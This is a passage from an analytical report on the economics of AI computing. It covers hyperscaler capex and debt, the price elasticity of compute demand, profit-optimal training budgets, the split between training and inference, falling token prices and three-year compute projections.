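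So far, large cloud companies can borrow the difference. Under Bank of America's estimate, they would be about $163 billion short of cash in 2027, and Goldman Sachs expects their borrowing to grow by $400 billion that year. Another year of fast growth would be harder to fund. If capex rose by another 50% in 2028 while cash from operations grew by 20% from the roughly $1 trillion that Bank of America's figures imply for 2027, the gap between them would reach about $545 billion.

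Moody's counts about $770 billion of adjusted debt at the five largest companies in mid-2026, plus $2.8 trillion of other commitments. About $1 trillion of that is leases on data centres the companies have yet to occupy. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) cites a lower Moody's estimate of $460 billion for six companies, which covers direct debt. Oracle is the weakest borrower of the five, rated one notch above junk by S&P Global, and may have to slow its spending first. The other four have strong balance sheets.

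After the autumn results, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day and Amazon's by about 7%, while Microsoft's rose in extended trading. AI spending was only one of the causes, since Alphabet's search business had slowed and both Alphabet and Amazon had missed revenue forecasts. UBS considers project delays and mergers more likely than a general collapse, partly because neoclouds, the most heavily indebted group, account for only about 8% of AI capex. The research firm Gartner is more pessimistic. Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026) reports the firm's warning that companies may have to write down the value of more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030.

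A deliberate slowdown for safety reasons could also reduce spending, and Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar forecast assumes no serious slowdown. Short pauses would have little effect. A developer that stopped training for two weeks would lose about 4% of its training time for the year, but it would still owe rent on its chips and could use them for other work. A pause of a year or more could reduce spending more, because cloud companies could cancel orders for sites they had not yet started.

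### A range of budgets to 2030

UBS's estimate of $1 trillion for 2026 is a convenient base because it covers the whole industry. The table applies three sets of growth rates to it and gives the results in trillions of dollars.

| Case | Growth in 2027 | Growth after 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Central | 40% | 15% | 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.61 | 2.13 |
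| High | 60% | 40% | 1.0 | 1.60 | 2.24 | 4.39 |

The 2027 rates come from the forecasts above, but the later ones are judgements. UBS expects spending to rise only 7% in 2028, to $1.5 trillion. The central case is somewhat higher because companies have tended to raise their plans during the year. The four companies' forecasts for 2026 rose by about 14% between January and October. The high case would need much more power, memory and borrowing than companies have yet secured.

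All three cases are in ordinary dollars, so the matching price-performance trend is Epoch AI's 45% a year, not the inflation-adjusted 49%.

### Whether cheaper computing raises spending

When computing gets cheaper, customers usually buy more of it, which is known as the rebound effect. Whether they also spend more depends on how strongly they respond. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 0.5, a 1% fall in price increases the quantity customers want by about 0.5%. If e stays constant as the price changes,

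quantity = A × price^(−e)

spending = price × quantity = A × price^(1 − e)

where A stands for everything else that affects demand. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives the same condition for AI services, which is that a lower price raises total spending only if e is greater than 1.

On the trend Epoch AI measured, a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, so the price of a given amount of performance falls by about 33% a year. If e is 0.5, spending falls by about 18% a year (0.67^0.5 ≈ 0.82).

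| Elasticity | Computing bought | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +49% | No change |
| 1.5 | +82% | +22% |

Customers buy more computing in every row, but they increase their spending only in the last one.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Nobody appears to have measured the elasticity for AI computing as a whole. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing, and two other studies cover large language models.

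| Market | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Groups of cloud virtual machines | 0.63–0.94 |
| Spot and on-demand cloud computing | About 0.5 |
| Language models, short run | Just above 1 |
| Language models on OpenRouter | Below 1 overall |

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide the fourth estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. They call the estimate preliminary and conclude that cheaper tokens have limited scope to raise total spending. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that demand responded weakly overall, although some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new uses that total token use rose. Because both studies use OpenRouter data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between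 independent sources would be.

The response could be stronger over longer periods because developers need time to build products around cheaper models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* separates market growth from heavier use of computing within each task. If a 1% fall in price led people to run 0.5% more tasks and use 0.7% more tokens per task, e would be about 1.2. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from reasoning models has almost no natural limit, because they can keep using more computing to improve their answers. This makes a high elasticity plausible, but customers would still have to value the better answers enough to pay for them.

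An elasticity for tokens can't be applied directly to chips. In the earlier example of Anthropic's 2025 accounts, customers paid $1.67 for each dollar Anthropic spent on inference computing. Suppose computing costs fall by 33% and the company passes on only that 33-cent saving. The token price then falls by 20%, to $1.34. With a token elasticity of 1.2, customers use 30% more tokens, but the company spends 13% less on computing (0.67 × 1.30 = 0.87). If it cut its prices by the full 33%, customers would use 62% more tokens and its computing bill would rise by 8%.

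Token prices also fall for reasons unrelated to chips. In a later article with the same main title, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen about a thousandfold. Chips improving at 49% a year would take 17 years to produce such a fall. If better software halves the number of operations per token and customers respond by using twice as many tokens, the number of chips needed stays the same.

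### Why rising use doesn't prove a rebound

The use of AI has grown as computing has become cheaper, but some of that growth came from better models and from more companies learning how to use them. These changes increase A in the formula, so demand would have grown even at a constant price.

The figures for 2026 suggest that most of the growth in capex came from a rise in A. For a 33% fall in the price of computing to raise capex by 90% on its own, the elasticity would have to be about 2.6, more than twice the highest estimate in the table. With an elasticity of 1.2, the same price fall would raise spending by only 8%. Rents for existing chips also rose in 2026, and customers still wanted more.

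Improvements in quality make the price hard to define. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes data in which the average price customers paid per token stayed fairly flat as they moved to better models, even though the price of a given level of intelligence fell. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* (asator) quotes the later article by Demirer and colleagues, which found that the typical intelligence score of models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

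A better test would use a price cut on an unchanged model while demand for similar models was steady. Even that could overstate how much the whole market responds, because some of the new users would come from rival models.

An elasticity of 1, at which cheaper chips leave budgets unchanged, is a reasonable central assumption. For each 33% fall in price, an elasticity of 0.7 would lower spending by 11%, and one of 1.3 would raise it by 13%. Applying these adjustments to capex plans for 2027 would count expected price changes twice, because companies have already taken them into account. The adjustments are more useful for later years that published plans don't cover.

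### A model of profitable training budgets

Elasticity describes what customers do, but an AI developer also has to decide how much to spend on a better model. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, calculate how a company that cares only about profit would make this choice. In their model, one company has a monopoly. It chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens it sells, t. The model's quality is

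quality = the lesser of a × n^α and b × d^α

where a and b measure how efficiently the company uses parameters and data. The authors set α at about 0.3. Doubling quality then takes ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, or about 100 times the training compute, if algorithms stay the same.

Customers pay more for better models, but the price falls as the company sells more tokens. The company's profit is

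profit = price × t − (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

where E is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. The 6 and the 2 are the FLOP counts for training and inference given earlier.

The result depends most on γ, which sets how fast customers' maximum price rises with quality. At γ = −1, the maximum price rises linearly with quality. At γ = 0, it rises logarithmically, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount. The authors treat γ = 0 as a reasonable default but are very unsure about it.

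They assume that each year hardware improves by 37% and algorithms become three times as efficient. Profitable training spending could then grow at most 4.11-fold a year at γ = 0 and 7.59-fold at γ = −1. They find that the 5-fold annual growth in training compute reported by Epoch AI exceeds the limit for most values of γ. The two rates match only at γ ≈ −0.77, where customers value extra quality almost as much at high levels as at low ones.

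The comparison mixes units, since the limits apply to dollars and the 5-fold growth applies to FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for growth in dollars is 3.5-fold, which is below the limit even at γ = 0. But spending below an upper limit isn't necessarily profitable, and Hao and Merrill say their limits could be tightened.

A direct estimate of the best budget is possible if the cost of inference is left out, since it matters less in this model as hardware improves. Writing g for −γ, the most profitable training budget grows each year by a factor of roughly

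(3^g × 1.37)^(1 ÷ (1 − 0.3g)) ÷ 1.37

| γ | Yearly growth in the most profitable training budget |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none |
| −0.5 | 2.0-fold |
| −0.8 | 3.5-fold |
| −1 | 5.5-fold |

The observed 3.5-fold growth is profitable at γ ≈ −0.8, close to the authors' own break-even value. Using Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 49% barely changes this result. Their main conclusion therefore holds despite the mistake in units. Within this model, training budgets are growing too fast unless customers keep paying nearly in proportion for better quality.

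A shortage of training data would make the growth even harder to justify. If data is fixed, the best model size is fixed too, so cheaper hardware reduces the amount worth spending on training.

### Rivalry and future revenue

AI developers compete, which can lead each of them to spend more than a monopoly would. Suppose a better model costs $3 billion to train, adds $1 billion to the industry's profits before training costs, and takes another $4 billion in profit from a rival. A monopoly wouldn't train it, because with no rival to take profit from, it would gain only $1 billion. Each of two competitors would, because it would gain $5 billion. If both train one, the transfers cancel out, and each has spent $3 billion to gain $1 billion.

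Denar.mk describes OpenAI's spending as an effort to keep up with Anthropic, and reports that both companies have started cutting the prices of some models. This rivalry could explain why training budgets grow so quickly, but it doesn't make the spending profitable for the industry.

Developers also spend on training in the hope of future revenue, which the model leaves out because it covers a single period. A company that expects its sales to triple can triple its training budget without spending a larger share of its income. OpenAI expects its revenue to grow almost that fast in 2027, from about $36 billion to $105 billion. Revenue would then have to grow by about 49% a year to reach $350 billion in 2030. If training costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, they would soon exceed that revenue.

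Hao and Merrill also leave out the possibility that better models speed up AI research itself, or that the models' value to customers rises faster than their quality. Either could justify larger budgets. A developer that relies on these possibilities needs investors who share its expectations, because the revenue would arrive years after it paid for training.

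## Dividing spending between training and inference

A developer has to divide its computing power between building new models and running the ones it already has. The split limits how large a training run can be and how many customers the developer can serve.

### Four uses that compete for chips

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Post-training covers all later training, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training then makes successful behaviour more likely. Experiments test ideas for both stages. Serving users brings in revenue straight away, while the other three uses of compute pay off only if a later model sells.

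Some computing is hard to classify as training or inference. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, so it resembles inference although its purpose is training. Researchers also use their company's models in their work. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Both belong under research and development, because neither adds to the inference available to customers.

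### What is known about the shares

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and was on course for about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Both figures are based on press reports. For 2024, Epoch AI adds $3 billion for training models to $2 billion for research computing. It gets the $2 billion by doubling $1 billion of amortisation, because it assumes OpenAI spread the cost over two years. If OpenAI spread it over four, the 2024 total would be $7 billion.

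Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference. Anthropic's figures allow a direct comparison of training and inference.

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 (projected) | About $9 billion | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |

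Anthropic put about 60% of its compute spending into research and development and 40% into inference. Epoch AI took these figures from projections that the press reported in December 2025, so the final accounts may differ.

Revenue gives a rough estimate of the split at other companies. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its revenue for the year is about $36 billion. If it earned $1.67 per dollar spent on inference, as Anthropic did in 2025, it would spend about $22 billion on inference, or 43% of the total. The true share could be higher because OpenAI also serves many free users.

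Smaller companies might need fewer experiments if they can learn from the leaders' published work. Denain and Wu tested this idea for Epoch AI using the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed before going public. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research compute to final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject the idea.

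These shares can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. A split measured at 2025 spending levels may no longer apply.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute

OpenAI's research budget grew by about 80% in 2025, yet GPT-5, its main new model that year, probably took less compute to train than the model before it. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

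Epoch AI attributes the break to a change in where extra compute improved models the most. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still reach the same performance.

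| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Same performance, newer methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more training tasks and experiments, and each experiment costs more on a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the faster route because it was under pressure from rivals, particularly in coding.

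The dollar amounts are uncertain. In a footnote, Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. Even $500 million would be a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. A developer's budget can therefore double while its largest training run shrinks, if it spends the difference on experiments.

Epoch AI expected the pause in growth to be short and predicted that GPT-6, then unreleased, would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training becomes $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, which equals the entire pre-training bill in the GPT-4.5 example. After that, developers can only keep increasing post-training by making the entire run larger.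 Shortages of good training tasks could slow the growth in post-training.

### When a smaller model pays for itself

A smaller model costs less per token it processes. But without better methods, it has to train on more data to match a larger model, which can make its training more expensive. The savings from running it exceed that extra cost only if enough people use the model.

The FLOP counts given earlier, six per parameter for each training token and two for each token served, lead to a simple formula:

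break-even tokens = extra training FLOP ÷ (2 × parameters saved)

Take the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule that the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. Under that rule, a model with half the parameters would normally get a quarter of the compute, or 5 trillion tokens, and would perform worse. Suppose that it catches up with the larger model after training on 30 trillion. Its training then takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the break-even point is

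3 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 50 billion) = 30 trillion tokens

At 100 billion tokens a day, a service would need 300 days to reach that number. Many models don't stay in use that long.

The calculation treats every FLOP as equally expensive, but chips often run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training a model. If utilisation is 30% in training and 10% in generation, each useful FLOP costs three times as much in generation, and the break-even point falls to 10 trillion tokens, or 100 days.

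| Training tokens for the smaller model | Extra training FLOP | Break-even at equal cost per FLOP | Break-even if serving costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 15 trillion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |
| 30 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 30 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
| 40 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 60 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |

The assumed amount of extra data matters more than anything else in the table, and a developer also has to find that much good text. But tokens that the model generates during reinforcement learning and internal research count towards the break-even point, so a company may reach it well before it would from customer use alone.

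GPT-5 was probably a better deal than this, because the newer methods reduced both the cost of training and the size of the model. Smaller models can be much cheaper to serve. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, lists its price at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for the smaller GPT-4o. At those prices, the same money buys ten times as much output from GPT-4o. Reasoning models lose some of that advantage because they write much longer answers.

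### The falling price of a fixed capability

Once one developer has reached a given level of capability, others can usually provide it for less. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists several reasons. Better training lets small models match older large ones, often through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's output. Better serving software lowers the cost of each token. Newer models may also need fewer tokens to solve a problem, and newer chips do more operations per dollar.

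In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token was nearly three times as expensive. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year (3^1.5 = 5.2).

Gundlach and colleagues measured the trend over many more models. They collected token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025, always taking the cheapest provider, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests. This gives the cost of running a whole benchmark. They then fitted an equation of the form

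log(cost) = constant + a × score + b × time

with the scores adjusted so that a gain close to 0% or 100% counts for more. The value of b shows how fast cost changes for a given score. The main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Fall for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 4.6× |
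| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 4.7× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2× | – |

The authors summarise this as a fall of five to ten times a year. The software result is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in costs. When they included every model instead of only the best, the falls were smaller on all three benchmarks, at 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6 times.

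How fast costs fall also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, they fell about 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Prices seem to drop fastest soon after models first reach a level, so applying the early rate for many years would probably overstate the decline.

### Separating hardware from algorithms and competition

Only part of this fall comes from chips. Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes using open models, which any company can download and run. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to cost, so their price trend mostly reflects better technology. Dividing the open-model trend by the improvement in hardware gives the contribution of algorithms. Dividing the overall trend by the open-model trend gives a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking profit margins.

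Their hardware adjustment contains a small mistake. They divide by 1.43, which would be right if the cost of a given amount of performance fell by 30% a year. But they cite Rahman's estimate that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, so the divisor should be 1.3, which the table uses.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Better algorithms | 3.5× | 3.6× |
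| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The correction raises the algorithmic estimate from about 3.2 to about 3.5. Using Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 49% lowers it to 3.1. All three estimates are close to the paper's conclusion of about threefold a year. With Rahman's rate, hardware accounts for only 11–16% of the total fall, measured in logarithms.

The competition estimates are much weaker, because they differ greatly between the two benchmarks and the intervals for open models and all models overlap heavily. "Algorithms" here covers everything left over after the other two adjustments, including better training data, distillation and serving software.

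The fall in AI prices is therefore a poor guide to how much more computing a dollar will buy.

### Why estimates of token prices disagree

Epoch AI's earlier estimates were far higher than those of Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given benchmark score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

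Those estimates compare prices per million tokens and ignore how many tokens each model uses, so a reasoning model with a low price per token can still produce an expensive answer. Epoch AI later acknowledged this weakness and added that the estimates were unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that had trained on the test material.

In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI measured the cost of a fixed level of performance across five benchmarks. They found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

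A much slower fall appears in work by Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, which builds a price index like the ones governments use to measure inflation. Zhu combined archived list prices with a single capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks, and fitted

log(price per token) = constant + b × capability + month effect

The month effects show that the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms) from January 2025 to July 2026. An index that followed each model's own price would have recorded a fall of 7%, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price.

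| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's early estimates | Token price of a fixed score | 9–900× |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of a fixed level of performance | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5–10× |
| Zhu | List price per token at a fixed capability, across all models | 1.7× |

Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the other estimates follow the cheapest or best. That explains only some of the gap, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models above two levels of capability, and their prices fell by factors of only 1.6 and 2.3 a year. The estimates also cover different periods, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026.

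The result depends on how the capability scale is built. Zhu suspected that models might have trained on six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale. Removing all six barely changed the ranking of models but changed the distances between them, which reduced the yearly fall from 40% to 29%. Other statistical choices raised it to 59%. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the index fell about 7-fold a year unweighted and about 21-fold when weighted by use. The customers in that sample were moving towards cheaper ways to get the same capability.

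### Price per token and price per task

Customers usually want a finished task, so the more useful price is

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × average price per token ÷ success rate

All three terms can change at once. Zhu also tried to build an index of this price, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. One version of the index rose by 0.79 a year in logarithms and another fell by 0.48, and both intervals include zero. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The November version of the paper withdraws an earlier result for this reason.

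The average price per token depends on the kind of work. A coding agent rereads the same files and instructions at every step, and providers charge much less for this repeated, or cached, input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks run on the model Kimi K3 at its lowest reasoning setting, using list prices.

| | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
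| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

These shares imply that an output token costs five times as much as a new input token and 50 times as much as a cached one. Halving the price of output would cut the bill by 27%, compared with only 13% for cached input, even though cached input makes up nine-tenths of the tokens.

Zhu's index uses a mix of three input tokens for every output token and applies no discount for cached input. At Kimi K3's prices, that mix costs about six times as much per token as the coding agent's mix. A provider could therefore lower customers' bills by sharply cutting the price of cached input, and the index would not change.

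A setting with a lower price per attempt can cost more overall if it fails more often. On one problem in its original wording, the agent succeeded 47% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 99% at higher ones. Even if checking for failures were free, the lowest setting would save money only if each attempt cost less than about 47% (0.47 ÷ 0.99) as much as an attempt at a higher setting.

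### Whether longer reasoning keeps costs high

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress brings a lasting rise in the cost of using AI, an argument Epoch AI summarised and responded to in February 2026. He reasons that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well, and someone has to pay for those outputs every time the model is used. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but the cost of inference grows with each additional user.

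He also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of compute. He cites two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model, which show scores on a mathematics test. With 100 times as much inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Because the gains follow the logarithm of compute, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times (100²) as much reinforcement learning.

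Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that extra inference is frequently the cheaper way to improve results, but it disagrees about how long the cost stays high. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it and the price falls tenfold each year, the task would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

That example uses the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range. If the cost fell fivefold a year, the task would still cost $2,000 after two years. If it fell by only 40% a year, the rate of Zhu's per-token index, the task would cost $18,000. Epoch AI also notes that capable models may have a minimum size and that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, both of which would slow the fall in cost.

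Epoch AI mainly objects that there is little evidence on the returns to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts had no numbers on the compute axis, and a better training method can change the slope. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale.

The evidence supports Ord on the cost of using the best model and Epoch AI on the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, and that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference. They also found that the cost of achieving a fixed score fell quickly. Suppose the best model completes a task for $10. A year later, the new best model might cost $30, at the low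 end of the 3-to-18 range, while a cheaper one might match the old result for $2. The rising costs that Ord describes therefore fall mostly on customers who always need the best model rather than on those who can wait a year.

Rising costs may also reflect larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates a model that thinks longer about the same problem from one that takes on a bigger job, for which a person would also charge more. In a separate article, Redwood Research estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time. That share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer.

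If a customer had to pay for two attempts per success, the figure would be about 6%, plus the cost of checking the work. This is strong evidence that inference costs won't soon make AI too expensive to use. It doesn't show how much computing inference will need, because longer tasks still take more chips. The evidence also doesn't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because that would require developers to publish their results with compute figures.

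### How token prices fell while rents rose

On NVIDIA's earnings call in November 2026, Colette Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, ITHome reported. She said the lower prices had increased AI use and demand for computing, which had pushed up rents for several generations of GPUs.

The hourly rent for a chip and the price per token can move in opposite directions, because a provider's cost per token is the rent divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour. A GPU that rents for $5 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time costs 50 cents per million tokens. If the rent rises to $6 and output triples to 30 million tokens, the cost falls 60%, to 20 cents per million.

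A threefold gain in six months would be very fast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, including growth from adding more chips. Better software and new chips probably explain part of the price fall, but other causes are likely.

The average price per token can fall without any change in list prices if customers shift to cheaper models. If half of all tokens cost $10 per million and half cost $1, the average is $5.50. If nine-tenths of tokens then come from the cheaper model, the average falls to $1.90, a drop of 65%. Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing to cause such a shift, as the best models became more expensive and everyday users moved to smaller ones. Providers can also cut their margins, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have done when they lowered some prices.

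The savings didn't bring rents down because demand was rising too. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. If demand grows tenfold and each chip produces only three times as many tokens, meeting it takes more than three times as many chips.

Hardware prices have shown the same contrast. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, noted that on one day in August, server makers were raising prices for NVIDIA's systems by about 17% while OpenAI claimed an 82% lower cost per completed task on a coding benchmark. Both OpenAI's claim and Kress's come from companies with products to sell. Zhu's index shows no fall in list prices for a given capability through July, so most of the 60% fall must have come from later price cuts, discounts, or customers switching to cheaper models.

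## Combining unit cost and spending into a compute projection

Before projecting growth in spending and in performance per dollar, a forecaster can check how much each has contributed to growth in compute so far. Epoch AI publishes one trend for the largest training runs and another for all AI chips sold, and the relative contributions differ between the two.

### Splitting the two trends

On Epoch AI's estimates, frontier training compute has grown 5-fold a year and its cost 3.5-fold, so spending's share of the growth, measured in logarithms, is

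ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 = 78%

Across the whole industry, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 1.68-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49).

| Yearly growth | Largest training runs | All AI chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5× | 2.5× |
| Spending | 3.5× | 1.68× (implied) |
| Compute per dollar | 1.43× (implied) | 1.49× |
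| Spending's share of growth | 78% | 56% |

The implied figures come from dividing one estimate by another, so they include the errors in both. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold for growth in training compute, which would put spending's share from 90% down to 70%. In the second column, the interval for performance per dollar (36–66% a year) gives a share of 45–66%.

Studies of longer periods also attribute most of the growth in training compute to spending. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth mainly to larger clusters, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reaches a similar conclusion for the years since 2018. These studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

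### Why the shares differ

Training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that their duration has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A longer run costs more because it occupies the chips for more hours, so the 3.5-fold growth in cost includes this effect. Removing it leaves 2.5-fold growth in the cost of each hour of the largest run:

5 = 1.4 (longer runs) × 2.5 (cost per hour) × 1.43 (compute per dollar)

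Even that 2.5-fold growth is faster than the 1.68-fold growth in total chip spending, which suggests that the largest run has taken a rising share of the world's chips. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing power of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year, about the same as the 2.3-fold growth in the total stock of NVIDIA chips. On those numbers, the share barely changed, and in either case it can't keep rising forever.

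The choice of dates matters at least as much. Epoch AI's quarterly spending table allows the same calculation for two periods ending in the last quarter of 2025.

| Starting quarter | Spending, yearly growth | Performance per dollar, yearly growth | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 2.7× | 1.40× | 75% |
| 2024 Q1 | 1.76× | 1.68× | 52% |

Starting a year earlier raises spending's share by 23 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the two trends. The first period includes the rush for H100s in 2023, when sales of computing power grew about 6-fold a year. The second mostly covers the move to Blackwell.

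These shares don't show what would have happened if chips had stopped improving. In the earlier estimate of how customers respond to price, an elasticity of 1.3 meant that a 33% fall in price raised spending by 13%. If that elasticity is right, better chips caused part of the growth in spending, and the share that spending explains on its own would fall from 56% to 43%. With an elasticity of 0.7, that share would rise to 70%.

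### A three-year projection

The table shows how much computing power companies would buy in the third year, as a multiple of what they buy now, for each dollar-weighted combination of growth rates. Each figure is the two yearly factors multiplied together, then cubed. All spending is in constant dollars.

| Yearly growth in spending | Performance per dollar grows 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.9× |
|---|---|---|---|
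| None | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 1.2× | 3.0 | 5.8 | 11.9 |
| 1.7× | 8.5 | 16.6 | 33.7 |
| 2.5× | 27.0 | 52.7 | 107.2 |

The central values, 1.5 and 1.7, continue the recent trends. A price-performance factor of 1.2 is close to the slowest of the older estimates, and 1.9 is the rate during the switch to Blackwell. Sustaining 1.9 for three years would take an unusually good series of new chips. Spending growth of 2.5-fold would nearly repeat the 2023–2025 pace from a far larger base.

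The middle cell is therefore a projection of past trends, and published budgets point to something lower. In the central budget case given earlier, spending grows 1.85-fold over three years. With the matching 45% rate for performance per dollar, the result is

1.85 × 1.45³ = 5.6

which is close to the cell for 1.2-fold spending growth. The high budget case gives 9.6 and the low one 3.8. A forecaster who trusts these budgets more than the trend should expect yearly purchases of computing power to grow about 6-fold in three years instead of 17-fold.

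If spending stopped growing, the computing power that companies buy each year would still rise 1.5-fold annually at the central rate, because the same money would buy better chips. That is much slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth, but annual purchases would more than triple in three years.

So far the trend has roughly held. Epoch AI sees some evidence of slower growth since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect the lull before Rubin sales began.

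### Testing one change at a time

Each row below changes one assumption in the central case. The last column converts the resulting difference into months of growth at the central rate of 2.55-fold a year.

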